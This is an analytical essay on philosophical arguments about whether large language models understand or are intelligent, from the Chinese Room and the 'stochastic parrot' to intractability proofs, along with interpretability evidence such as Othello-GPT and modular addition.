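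Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, whether or not passing would show intelligence. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One continuation was advice to punch the bear and then run to the store, and another was advice to place the sticks over your head. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals", and its answers included five, six, seven and ten. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model.

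Bender and Koller rely partly on evidence about how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. This is good evidence about how people learn, but it leaves open whether a machine could learn another way. Bender and Koller also argue that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes O needs a separate stored reply for each message, much as Descartes's counting argument assumed a separate arrangement for every occasion. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* starts from a similar infinity but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a system able to cope with it must have learned to generalise.

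Gilestro describes two experiments that bear on whether text contains enough to generalise from. In one, researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. In the other, researchers recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from inside Llama 2, a family of language models trained on text rather than maps. Neither result shows that a network means anything by "Paris", but O's trouble with the bear was practical, since it lacked information about what sticks and bears do. If text preserves the layout of a board or a continent, it may also preserve a good deal of that information.

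The argument also covers less than people who cite it tend to notice. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from anything that ties text to something else, such as photographs, exercises that mark how one passage relates to another, or code with tests of its expected output. Today's products get such training after the initial text prediction, and many learn from images too. Present systems add three and five without difficulty. That success doesn't refute the claim about pure text prediction, because the additional training may explain it, but it does mean that the octopus argument is no longer a reason to expect such failures from the products people use.

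Bender and Koller accept that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. They say this might follow if systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations, ever became as accurate as systems that learn from examples. They would then give up the premise that translation requires understanding, while still denying that the systems understand. This position is consistent, but if they did the same for every task that a text-only system mastered, nothing would remain of their forecast about what such systems can't do.

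Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that LLMs can't plausibly have those intentions. They don't predict from this what LLMs will be unable to do, and they accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from LLM outputs. On their view, a chatbot's reply about how to treat a burn has no literal meaning, but the person with the burn may still be right to follow it.

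### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". He accepts that LLMs process text extremely well, and often in a way that nobody can distinguish from human work, but he denies that they have any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability. Gilestro reconstructs the argument from Floridi's own statements:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
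2. LLMs work statistically on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning.
3. So LLMs lack intelligence.

Gilestro objects that the definitions guarantee the conclusion. Once someone accepts the first two lines, no behaviour could count against the third. They can dismiss a correct answer as sophisticated statistics, a chain of reasoning as simulated reasoning, and a reader's sense that the text means something as "semantic pareidolia", like seeing a face in a cloud.

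As it stands, this charge is a little unfair, because the premises of every valid argument guarantee its conclusion. The real problem is that the second line of Floridi's argument can be read in two ways. It may mean that the network's calculations operate on tokens. That is true, but nerve cells operate on chemicals and voltages, and people still think about meanings. Or it may mean that nothing the network does, at any level of description, amounts to dealing with meaning. That would support the conclusion, but it nearly restates it, so it needs evidence of its own. Gilestro would withdraw the charge if Floridi named a finding, about either behaviour or the system's inner workings, that would show that an LLM deals with meanings.

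Floridi's suspicion of readers' impressions has some support. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the similar term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language without sufficient evidence. People credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues. Freire and colleagues add that better performance could strengthen the illusion without making the belief in a mind any more justified. Their warning against inferring a mind from fluency is fair, but a person who forgets it will overestimate the system's inner life and may still judge correctly how well it drafts a contract.

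Gilestro reports that in 2023 Floridi supported his thesis by pointing to the brittleness of LLMs, their failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. Developers have since dealt with several of these problems. The case for the thesis has shifted from what LLMs do to how they do it, so it no longer predicts failure at any task.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that to say something in the full sense is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to. On his account, LLMs take on no such commitments, so the people who use their output carry all the responsibility for whether it is correct. He says outright that this denial isn't about capability. He also says he designed his criterion so that no behavioural evidence could satisfy it, because it concerns a system's position in a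 human practice.

Suppose an engineering firm uses a model to calculate the loads on a bridge. The model may calculate them better than any employee, but somebody has to sign for the calculation and face the consequences if the bridge falls. The model can't sign, however accurate its calculations are. A change in the law or in professional practice might allow it to, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that standing.

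### Feser and the stage magicians

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, criticized the *Nature* commentary in February 2026, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. The commentary describes general intelligence in terms of broad and deep ability in fields such as mathematics, language and science. Feser thinks this confuses intelligence with what follows from it. Water, for example, is clear, and liquid at room temperature. These features follow from its essence, which has to do with being H₂O, but they aren't that essence, and something with a different essence, such as heavy water, can share them.

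Feser holds that intelligence is essentially the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Mathematical ability comes from these capacities, though immaturity or brain damage can prevent them from producing it. On this account, a machine could pass the test without having any intelligence, just as an intelligent person could fail it.

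Heavy water is an awkward example for him, though, because it freezes at nearly 4°C, so a simple test can identify it, as with fool's gold. Feser thinks we don't need such a test for machines, because we already know how computers work. He compares them to stage magicians such as David Copperfield or Penn and Teller. We know that their shows aren't real magic, however astonishing they are, because sleight of hand could not produce real magic. In the same way, he argues, computers process symbols according to their physical properties and not their meanings, so they can only simulate intelligence. He calls this a conceptual point about the method, not a hypothesis competing with others to explain the evidence.

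How well the comparison works depends on what the audience wants. When a magician appears to saw an assistant in half, the advertised effect never happens. But when a computer multiplies two numbers correctly, or finds a proof that independent checkers accept, anyone who wanted the product or the proof gets a real one. Feser can reply that the computer still hasn't *grasped* the theorem. But his reason is that a process sensitive only to form can't yield a grasp of meaning. This is Searle's principle again, and people who accepted the systems reply won't accept it here.

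Feser's Catholic World Report essay predicts no failure that better engineering couldn't remove, although one passage sounds as if it does. Feser says that programs can often be "tripped up" because words and meanings don't match perfectly. People sometimes write "love" without meaning love, and often express love without using the word. But he immediately allows that more data or a better algorithm might get around such errors, and says that this would only make the simulation more convincing. His remark might still help in testing a particular model, because irony and euphemism are sensible places to look for mistakes. If the model handles them well, though, Feser's view of its nature will stay the same.

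### Does a mind need a living body?

Searle says that brains are machines and that brains think. In his view, the brain has the physical powers to produce understanding, much as a leaf has the chemistry for photosynthesis. He never claimed that only humans or animals can think. Experiments would have to show whether some other chemistry, perhaps a Martian's, could also produce understanding.

A biological requirement would matter if we wanted a physical product, such as the sugar a leaf makes by photosynthesis, which a computer simulation of the leaf can't make. But translations and diagnoses are information, and a simulation that delivers the right information has done the job, just as a computer simulating an adding machine really adds. So even if Searle is right that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, that gives no reason to expect a bad translation.

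The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains evolved to regulate bodies that must continually rebuild themselves to stay alive, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from that living material the way engineers separate software from hardware. But his argument is about consciousness, not intelligence, and he thinks that either can exist without the other. His view is therefore consistent with a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task and feels nothing.

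The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about agency and cognition. Food and danger matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, and it must pick out such things without being told in advance which features of the world are relevant. An algorithm, by contrast, works on a problem that somebody has already defined precisely. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no computation can fully capture how organisms recognise what is relevant.

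This argument does seem to have consequences for performance. If it is right, a purely computational system should do badly when nobody has decided in advance what counts as relevant. A company could test this by telling a system to find out why a factory's output has fallen, without listing the possible causes. Suppose the system discovers that a change to the bus timetable has been making the night shift late. A defender of the argument could say that the person who gave the instruction had already settled what was relevant by caring about the output. That reply has some force, but if a one-line instruction is always enough to explain away a success, we can no longer use the argument to predict which jobs the system will fail at. The argument also needs more support for its premise that only self-maintaining creatures can pick out what is relevant, because observing that organisms do it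 that way doesn't show that nothing else can.

Other writers say that understanding requires a body, but not a living one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad wondered whether anything could pass the Turing test without drawing on abilities to sense and move. If nothing could, that would limit what a text-only system can do, but long, apt conversations with such systems are evidence against this limit. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke has argued that a robot with layered systems for regulating its own body might ground both emotion and meaning. On this view, engineers could build the missing property. Harnad later said that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling. A critic who says this has moved from suggesting a possible limit on performance to denying that the machine has experience.

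### Is human cognition too hard to learn?

One recent argument is entirely about capability and requires no claim about whether machines understand. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with humanlike or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

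They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human being does in it. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that suits situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows. The standard is very low, because *A* only has to do slightly better than a random choice. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would suit a situation, a random choice is right 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long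 as its chance of success isn't negligible.

Their proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that is known to be hard. The other problem starts with samples that each pair a string of bits with a single further bit. The task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the further bit every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Complexity theorists have shown that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this in general. But if Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could do it by running her method on the samples and checking whether it found a program that beat chance. They conclude that she has no such method.

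Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that *D* means the distribution of human situations and behaviour in the claim about AI, but any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The proof therefore shows that for every learning method there is some distribution it cannot learn, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. To support the claim about AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn. Human behaviour is certainly not arbitrary, since people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

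Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step holds as well as it did before, so the proof would also imply that no one can feasibly train a computer to classify those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

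Someone might defend the proof by pointing out that people can carry out some algorithms whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute every algorithm in their heads. They would usually need pen and paper, and if the data included their intermediate steps, learning might become much easier. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, the failure to learn would be real but uninteresting.

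This objection seems to refute the proof, but not its conclusion. Guerzhoy says he hasn't shown that human cognition is learnable, and that no one has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. But in an abstract published by the Society for Mathematical Psychology, van Rooij uses the proof to argue that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Without the proof, that claim needs separate evidence. Even a sound proof would show only that learning the whole range of human behaviour from data is infeasible. A system could fall far short of that range and still be better than any person at many tasks.

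| Argument | Property said to be missing | Task failure predicted, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese Room | Meaning, which running a program can't supply | None, since the room passes by stipulation |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | The link between words and what speakers intend to convey about the world | Useful replies to new problems, such as the bear, from systems that learn only by predicting text |
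| Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from intentions | The intentions that give words literal meaning | None |
| Floridi's agency without intelligence | The processing of meanings | None in its current form |
| Fenoglio's asymmetric communication | The standing to make commitments | None that depends on capability, though a system can't take responsibility for its output |
| Feser's comparison with stage magic | The capacity to grasp concepts and reason with them | Errors where words and meanings come apart, which better engineering might remove |
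| Seth's argument from life | Consciousness | None |
| Jaeger and colleagues' argument from agency | An organism's sense of what is relevant to it | Coping with problems that nobody has put into a definite form |
| Harnad's argument from the senses | Abilities to sense and move, and later feeling | Possibly open-ended conversation, if the system has no body |
| van Rooij and colleagues' intractability proof | None | Learning humanlike behaviour in general from data |

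## Is "it only predicts the next word" a good argument?

People who deny that LLMs understand anything often argue that the model only predicts the next word, which is a much shorter argument than Searle's or Feser's. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) collects examples from the writer Cal Newport, who says that ChatGPT "doesn't create, it imitates", and Gary Marcus, who calls LLMs "little more than autocomplete on steroids".

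The idea's best-known name, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which described a language model as haphazardly stitching linguistic forms together "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. An LLM gives every possible next token a probability, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalls that Google turned the paper into an enormous news story by firing her co-authors. She has followed the phrase on social media ever since, at first because she was interested, as a linguist, in how a new phrase spreads.

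*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no intention to communicate lies behind a language model's text, and no model of the world or of what the reader is thinking, because nothing in its training data involved conveying thoughts to another person (quoted in Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025, *Deflating Deflationism*). A system might do a task well without intending to communicate anything, but without any model of the world it would probably do many tasks badly. Researchers can look inside a network for such a model.

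### From "predicts" to "only predicts"

Cappelen and Dever point out that "it is an X" doesn't imply "it is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player. A van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil, but it is also an artistic treasure. They call this inference the just-an-X fallacy and think its appeal is mostly rhetorical. Nobody doubts the painting's value after hearing what it is made of, because we know its other qualities well. The same wording is more persuasive when we are less sure of a thing's other qualities, as when someone says human brains are just networks of electrical signals.

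A more careful sceptic can add a premise:

1. LLMs are text predictors.
2. Their features as text predictors fully explain everything they do.
3. So LLMs are just text predictors.

Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has established the second line, for LLMs or for brains. They also ask what "everything they do" covers. If it includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that LLMs understand questions. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't, which the argument was supposed to prove.

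This charge of begging the question seems too quick. Two people can agree that "Paris" appeared on the screen after a question about the capital of France and still disagree about whether anything understood the question. A sceptic can describe outputs in this neutral way, without assuming anything about whether LLMs understand, and then argue that text prediction explains them so well that we needn't add understanding. But the sceptic still has to give that explanation in enough detail to cover the outputs.

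Someone who explains how "Paris" came to appear has accepted that it appeared, so the argument doesn't show that the system lacks the capability. Predicting text also doesn't exclude any task whose result is text. As Grzankowski and colleagues observe, continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and continuing a syllogism about Socrates is logic. The right continuation of "The hundredth prime number is" is 541. A system could predict that by finding it in a stored list, as LOOK-UP would, or by calculating it.

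### What the training objective leaves open

Next-token prediction is the objective of an LLM's first stage of training, and it does not describe how the finished network arrives at its output. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that LLMs only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers pretrain them to minimise prediction errors. A training objective is not a complete description of what a system does, and the inference also leaves out the later stages of training.

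In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise the same habit, which they call "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism"), a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By this reasoning, they say, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring. The comparison refutes the principle that a simple objective can produce only a simple system. It doesn't show that text prediction has produced a sophisticated one, and Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of online text. They add that in 2025 prediction still used the vast majority of the training data and computing power, despite the later training stages.

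A system's design can limit what it does. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory yields provable bounds on what a transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs, can compute under particular constraints. Such a proof identifies a computation that the network can't carry out unless its design or use changes, whereas "it only predicts the next word" doesn't identify any.

In one experiment, a network's mechanism changed while its training objective stayed the same. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Neel Nanda and others trained a very small transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13, not 126. The network was trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it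 had memorised the training examples. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out what had happened. The network had come to treat each number as an angle and to add two numbers by adding their angles. To find the answer to *a* + *b*, it gives every candidate *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

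which is 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is correct. Here *k* is the number of times the angles go round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. When *k* is 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well as it does. When *k* is larger, the neighbours drop back, but some distant wrong answers come close to 1. The network adds the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer does well on all of them. Two values are enough to show the effect for 55 + 71 (1 and 20 are illustrative):

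| Candidate answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Training rewarded correct answers throughout, with a small penalty for large internal numbers that favoured simple solutions. Networks trained without that penalty didn't make the jump. "It only predicts the next token" was true of the network both before and after the jump, so that description doesn't distinguish a system that fails on new sums from one that gets them right. This was a toy network with a single task, so we can't infer from it which method an LLM uses for anything, but it does show that we can't infer the method from the training objective either.

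### The board inside Othello-GPT

The Othello experiment that Gilestro mentions was an early test of whether a network trained only on sequences of symbols can form a model of the world they describe. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The move that placed a disc therefore doesn't determine its current colour, because later moves may have flipped it several times.

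Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token, such as C4, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy but left out every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal just 0.02% of the time.

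They then used *probes* to look for the board inside the network. As the network processes a game, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small separate program that learns to tell from those numbers whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The researchers trained the probes on some positions and tested them on others. The best probes got 1.7% of the squares wrong. Similar probes on an untrained network got roughly 26% wrong, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

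A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened in the calculation:

1. They gave the network part of a game and stopped its calculation at a middle layer.
2. They chose a square and adjusted the numbers until the probe reported a different state there, such as a black disc instead of a white one.
3. They let the calculation continue, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer so that traces of the old position wouldn't undo it.
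4. They compared the moves the network now predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

On the altered boards, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves that the network included and legal ones that it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The network could not have memorised replies to positions that no legal game can reach, but the method worked for those too, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

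Beckmann and Queloz repeat Li's analogy of a crow outside a window. The crow hears two people calling out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone then finds seeds on its perch, laid out like the current position. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to maintain that the crow is just repeating sounds.

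One doubt was that a more complicated probe might be working out part of the board itself, while simple probes, which can only draw a flat boundary between one kind of case and another, had been wrong about more than 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had been trained to detect the wrong thing. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, not as black or white. This is sensible because the rule for a legal move is then the same on every turn. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of the squares at the best layer, and the researchers could flip a disc in the model's internal representation just by adding one fixed list of numbers at each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting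 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned to represent the board layout.

But Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board correct. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough once few squares are empty. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent procedure. The experiments still refute the general claim that a system can't form a model of anything by learning to predict sequences. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how much of the real world an LLM models.

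### Tiers of understanding and a motley mix

Beckmann and Queloz look for similar structures in full-sized LLMs and arrange them in three tiers. *Conceptual understanding* means connecting the many appearances of one thing. In 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. Only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT does. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all, as in the addition modulo 113.

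These count as understanding if, as many epistemologists hold, understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. People who think understanding requires conscious experience can still reject the label, but the findings contradict the claim that LLMs contain only statistics about which words follow which.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running side by side, and they don't conclude that it works as we do. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92 while others compute its last digit, and together they give 95. The shallow mechanisms can also outweigh the better ones. Researchers found a circuit that handles the form of a syllogism correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid syllogism when its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions."

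Researchers can partly separate this mixture. Merullo and others, whose work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. So the parrot comparison may be accurate for one of a model's tasks and wrong for another. A critic who says which task, and which shortcut the model takes, has a real objection to a capability claim. The syllogisms are a good example, since anyone relying on the model to check arguments would want to test it on valid ones with silly premises.

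### What finding a representation shows

Researchers who find a pattern that correlates with bridges or discs usually call it a representation. According to Millière and Buckner, a pattern is a representation only if it carries information about the thing and the system uses that information. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". A probe may show that a pattern in the model carries the information that the subject is plural. If erasing that information makes the model write "is" instead of "are", the model was using it.

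A representation must also be able to be wrong. If a nerve cell in a frog responds to both flies and bees, its response to a bee is a mistake only if the cell's job is to detect flies. Millière and Buckner think that a history of selection can give a state such a job, and that training is such a history. They are less sure whether learning to predict text gives a model's states the job of tracking the world or only of tracking other text. Some philosophers argue that later training on human ratings gives them the job of tracking the world, because it selects for factually accurate answers.

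Cappelen and Dever think that ordinary conversation already gives us good evidence of ChatGPT's mind, and they doubt that this sort of research can reveal mental states. They argue that thinking doesn't require representations that a researcher could detect. They describe a speaker who has a module for the rules of grammar in her brain but normally builds her sentences with quick shortcuts, which the module checks and corrects only now and then. In their view she follows the rules, though someone who examined her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The checking could even happen outside her head, with a linguist correcting her. Likewise, failing to find the steps of a deduction inside an LLM wouldn't prove that it hadn't reasoned.

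They also argue that finding a pattern in a system isn't enough to show what the system represents. When researchers produce the image that most strongly activates some part of an image classifier and see a dog's snout in it, they are supplying the label themselves, since the image is only an arrangement of pixels. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever a person thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that the person was representing Argentina.

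This objection is less effective against the Othello experiments, because the researchers tested their label. They worked out which moves would be legal if the numbers stood for a black disc on a certain square, and the network then predicted nearly all of those moves and few others. Cappelen and Dever can still ask what makes the numbers *about* a disc, which is the problem of grounding again. But we don't need to answer that to find out whether the network will choose legal moves in an unfamiliar position.

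### Does a known origin lower the odds?

The best defence of the argument relies on what we know about how LLMs work, not on the word "just". In *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to the *Nature* commentary that Feser criticised, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes and comparing their outputs. Engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, even if they can't easily retrace the steps to a given output. According to Vannacci, this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without reference to understanding. We have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour, and our concept of intelligence came from human beings. Vannacci doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, but would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

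Grzankowski and colleagues call this the *etiological strategy*, because it relies on the causes of a system or its outputs. On some versions, like Vannacci's, understanding is superfluous; on others, like the parrot paper's, it is impossible for anything with such a history. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to the second kind that a network trained on human ratings may well learn to represent what people want and believe, so critics need evidence that it hasn't.

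An argument that understanding is superfluous has to show that we can't accept both the causal explanation and the one in terms of understanding, and that the causal one is better. The first part is hard to show. A complete description of a woman's nerve cells as she does a sum is compatible with the explanation that she knows how to add. Similarly, a description of the angle-adding circuit is compatible with the claim that the network can add, because it explains how the network adds.

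It is also hard to show that the causal explanation is better. "Its developers trained it to predict text" is simple, but it would fit any output, so it doesn't help anyone forecast the next one. "It has learned to add modulo 113" implies that the network will get new sums right, which a test could disprove.

Vannacci's demand for behaviour that the mechanism can't explain looks impossible to meet, because a computer's operations always account for what it does. Presumably a brain's do too, and if neuroscientists completed the explanation, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that the word "intelligence" is defined by the human case, so explaining how people think couldn't show that they lack it. But then the objection to the LLM would be that it isn't human, rather than that its mechanism is known. Hussain and colleagues also discuss that view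 ("it's just a machine"). They accept that it is valid if cognition is human by definition, but they think it is needlessly restrictive, since researchers have learned a lot by extending such concepts to animals.

The defence is partly right because, as Maudlin argued, the same output can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. A person's report of pain is good evidence that they are in pain. An LLM has learned from text full of such reports, so we should expect it to produce them whether or not it feels anything, and Grzankowski and colleagues agree that here the causal explanation plausibly does compete with one that appeals to pain. Some evidence of ability is weaker for the same reason. A medical student who passes a written exam can probably apply much of that knowledge on a ward, because the two abilities usually go together in people. A system that has read thousands of exam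 questions may be good at exams and not much else, so it is reasonable to be less confident that its success will carry over to other conditions.

That lower starting point makes a large difference before anyone has tested the system under those conditions, but often very little afterwards. Suppose that, after some impressive result, an observer would give odds of 4 to 1 that a person had a general method, but only 1 to 4 that an LLM did. In the invented example of the ten new problems, eight correct answers multiplied the odds by about 2,600, which would raise the LLM's odds to about 650 to 1 in favour. Someone who began at 10,000 to 1 against would still be at nearly 4 to 1 against, but would need a good reason for starting there. "It predicts the next word" isn't a good reason, because it is equally true of networks that calculate their answers and networks that have memorised them.

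## Do a model's mistakes show that it does not understand?

A network that has memorised its answers fails on different questions from one that calculates them, so we can learn something from a model's mistakes that we can't learn from its training objective. Many people who deny that LLMs understand point to a model that solves an olympiad problem and then fails at one from primary school, and conclude that it can't have understood the olympiad problem either.

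Grzankowski and colleagues call this the *robustness strategy* and compare it to the reasoning of a tutor. A student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set, so the tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated or had memorised the answers to old questions. For a model M and a capacity C, such as arithmetic, the argument runs:

1. If M has C, it should perform robustly across any type of task for which C is enough.
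2. M fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that M has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes.

The conclusion is cautious, and evidence can count on either side, since good results on the other teachers' tests would have raised our confidence. The phrase "for which C is enough" causes difficulty, because hardly any task requires only arithmetic. The student also has to read the question and keep track of intermediate results, and can get the answer wrong by failing at either.

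### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished *competence*, the ability a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. To avoid assuming that a machine has knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. They observe that psychologists use the distinction to explain both people's successes and their failures, whereas researchers who study LLMs use it almost entirely to discount successes.

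Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, which is judging a non-human system by standards that fit only the human way of doing a task. One of the two kinds they describe is *auxiliary oversight*, which is assuming that a model lacks a competence because it failed a test of it, even though something else may have caused the failure. For example, a model may miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because it receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this error to a limitation of perception rather than of thought. A person who had heard the word but never seen it written might also miscount.

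This explains the failure, but the failure is still evidence against the claim that the model can count letters in ordinary text. A crossword editor who needs a letter count still gets a wrong one. Given the explanation, though, the failure doesn't show that the model can't count things it can tell apart. Anyone can test whether it can by typing the word with a space between the letters.

Sometimes a model answers wrongly because of the form of the question. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, because answering required the models to comment on the sentences as well as track their grammar. Similar evidence comes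 from a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a model that couldn't answer in the test's format but could still show the ability through the probabilities it gave to different endings.

Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

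A model may also fail because it does too little computation for the problem. One experimental model that could repeat its internal processing was given a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to fill the blank in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Or one mechanism may interfere with another. In networks that learn to add modulo 113, memorised answers can keep causing errors for a while after the general method has formed.

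The second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that if a model performs as well as people but uses a substantially different method, its method can't be general. The network that adds by turning numbers into angles gets new sums right, though nobody learns to add that way at school. Millière and Rathkopf require a method to be general and flexible, but not to be the one people use, so they would still deny competence to a table of memorised sums, the counterpart of LOOK-UP. Grzankowski and colleagues raise a related difficulty about how closely a model's behaviour must match a person's. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is far from obvious that a system without that discomfort has no beliefs.

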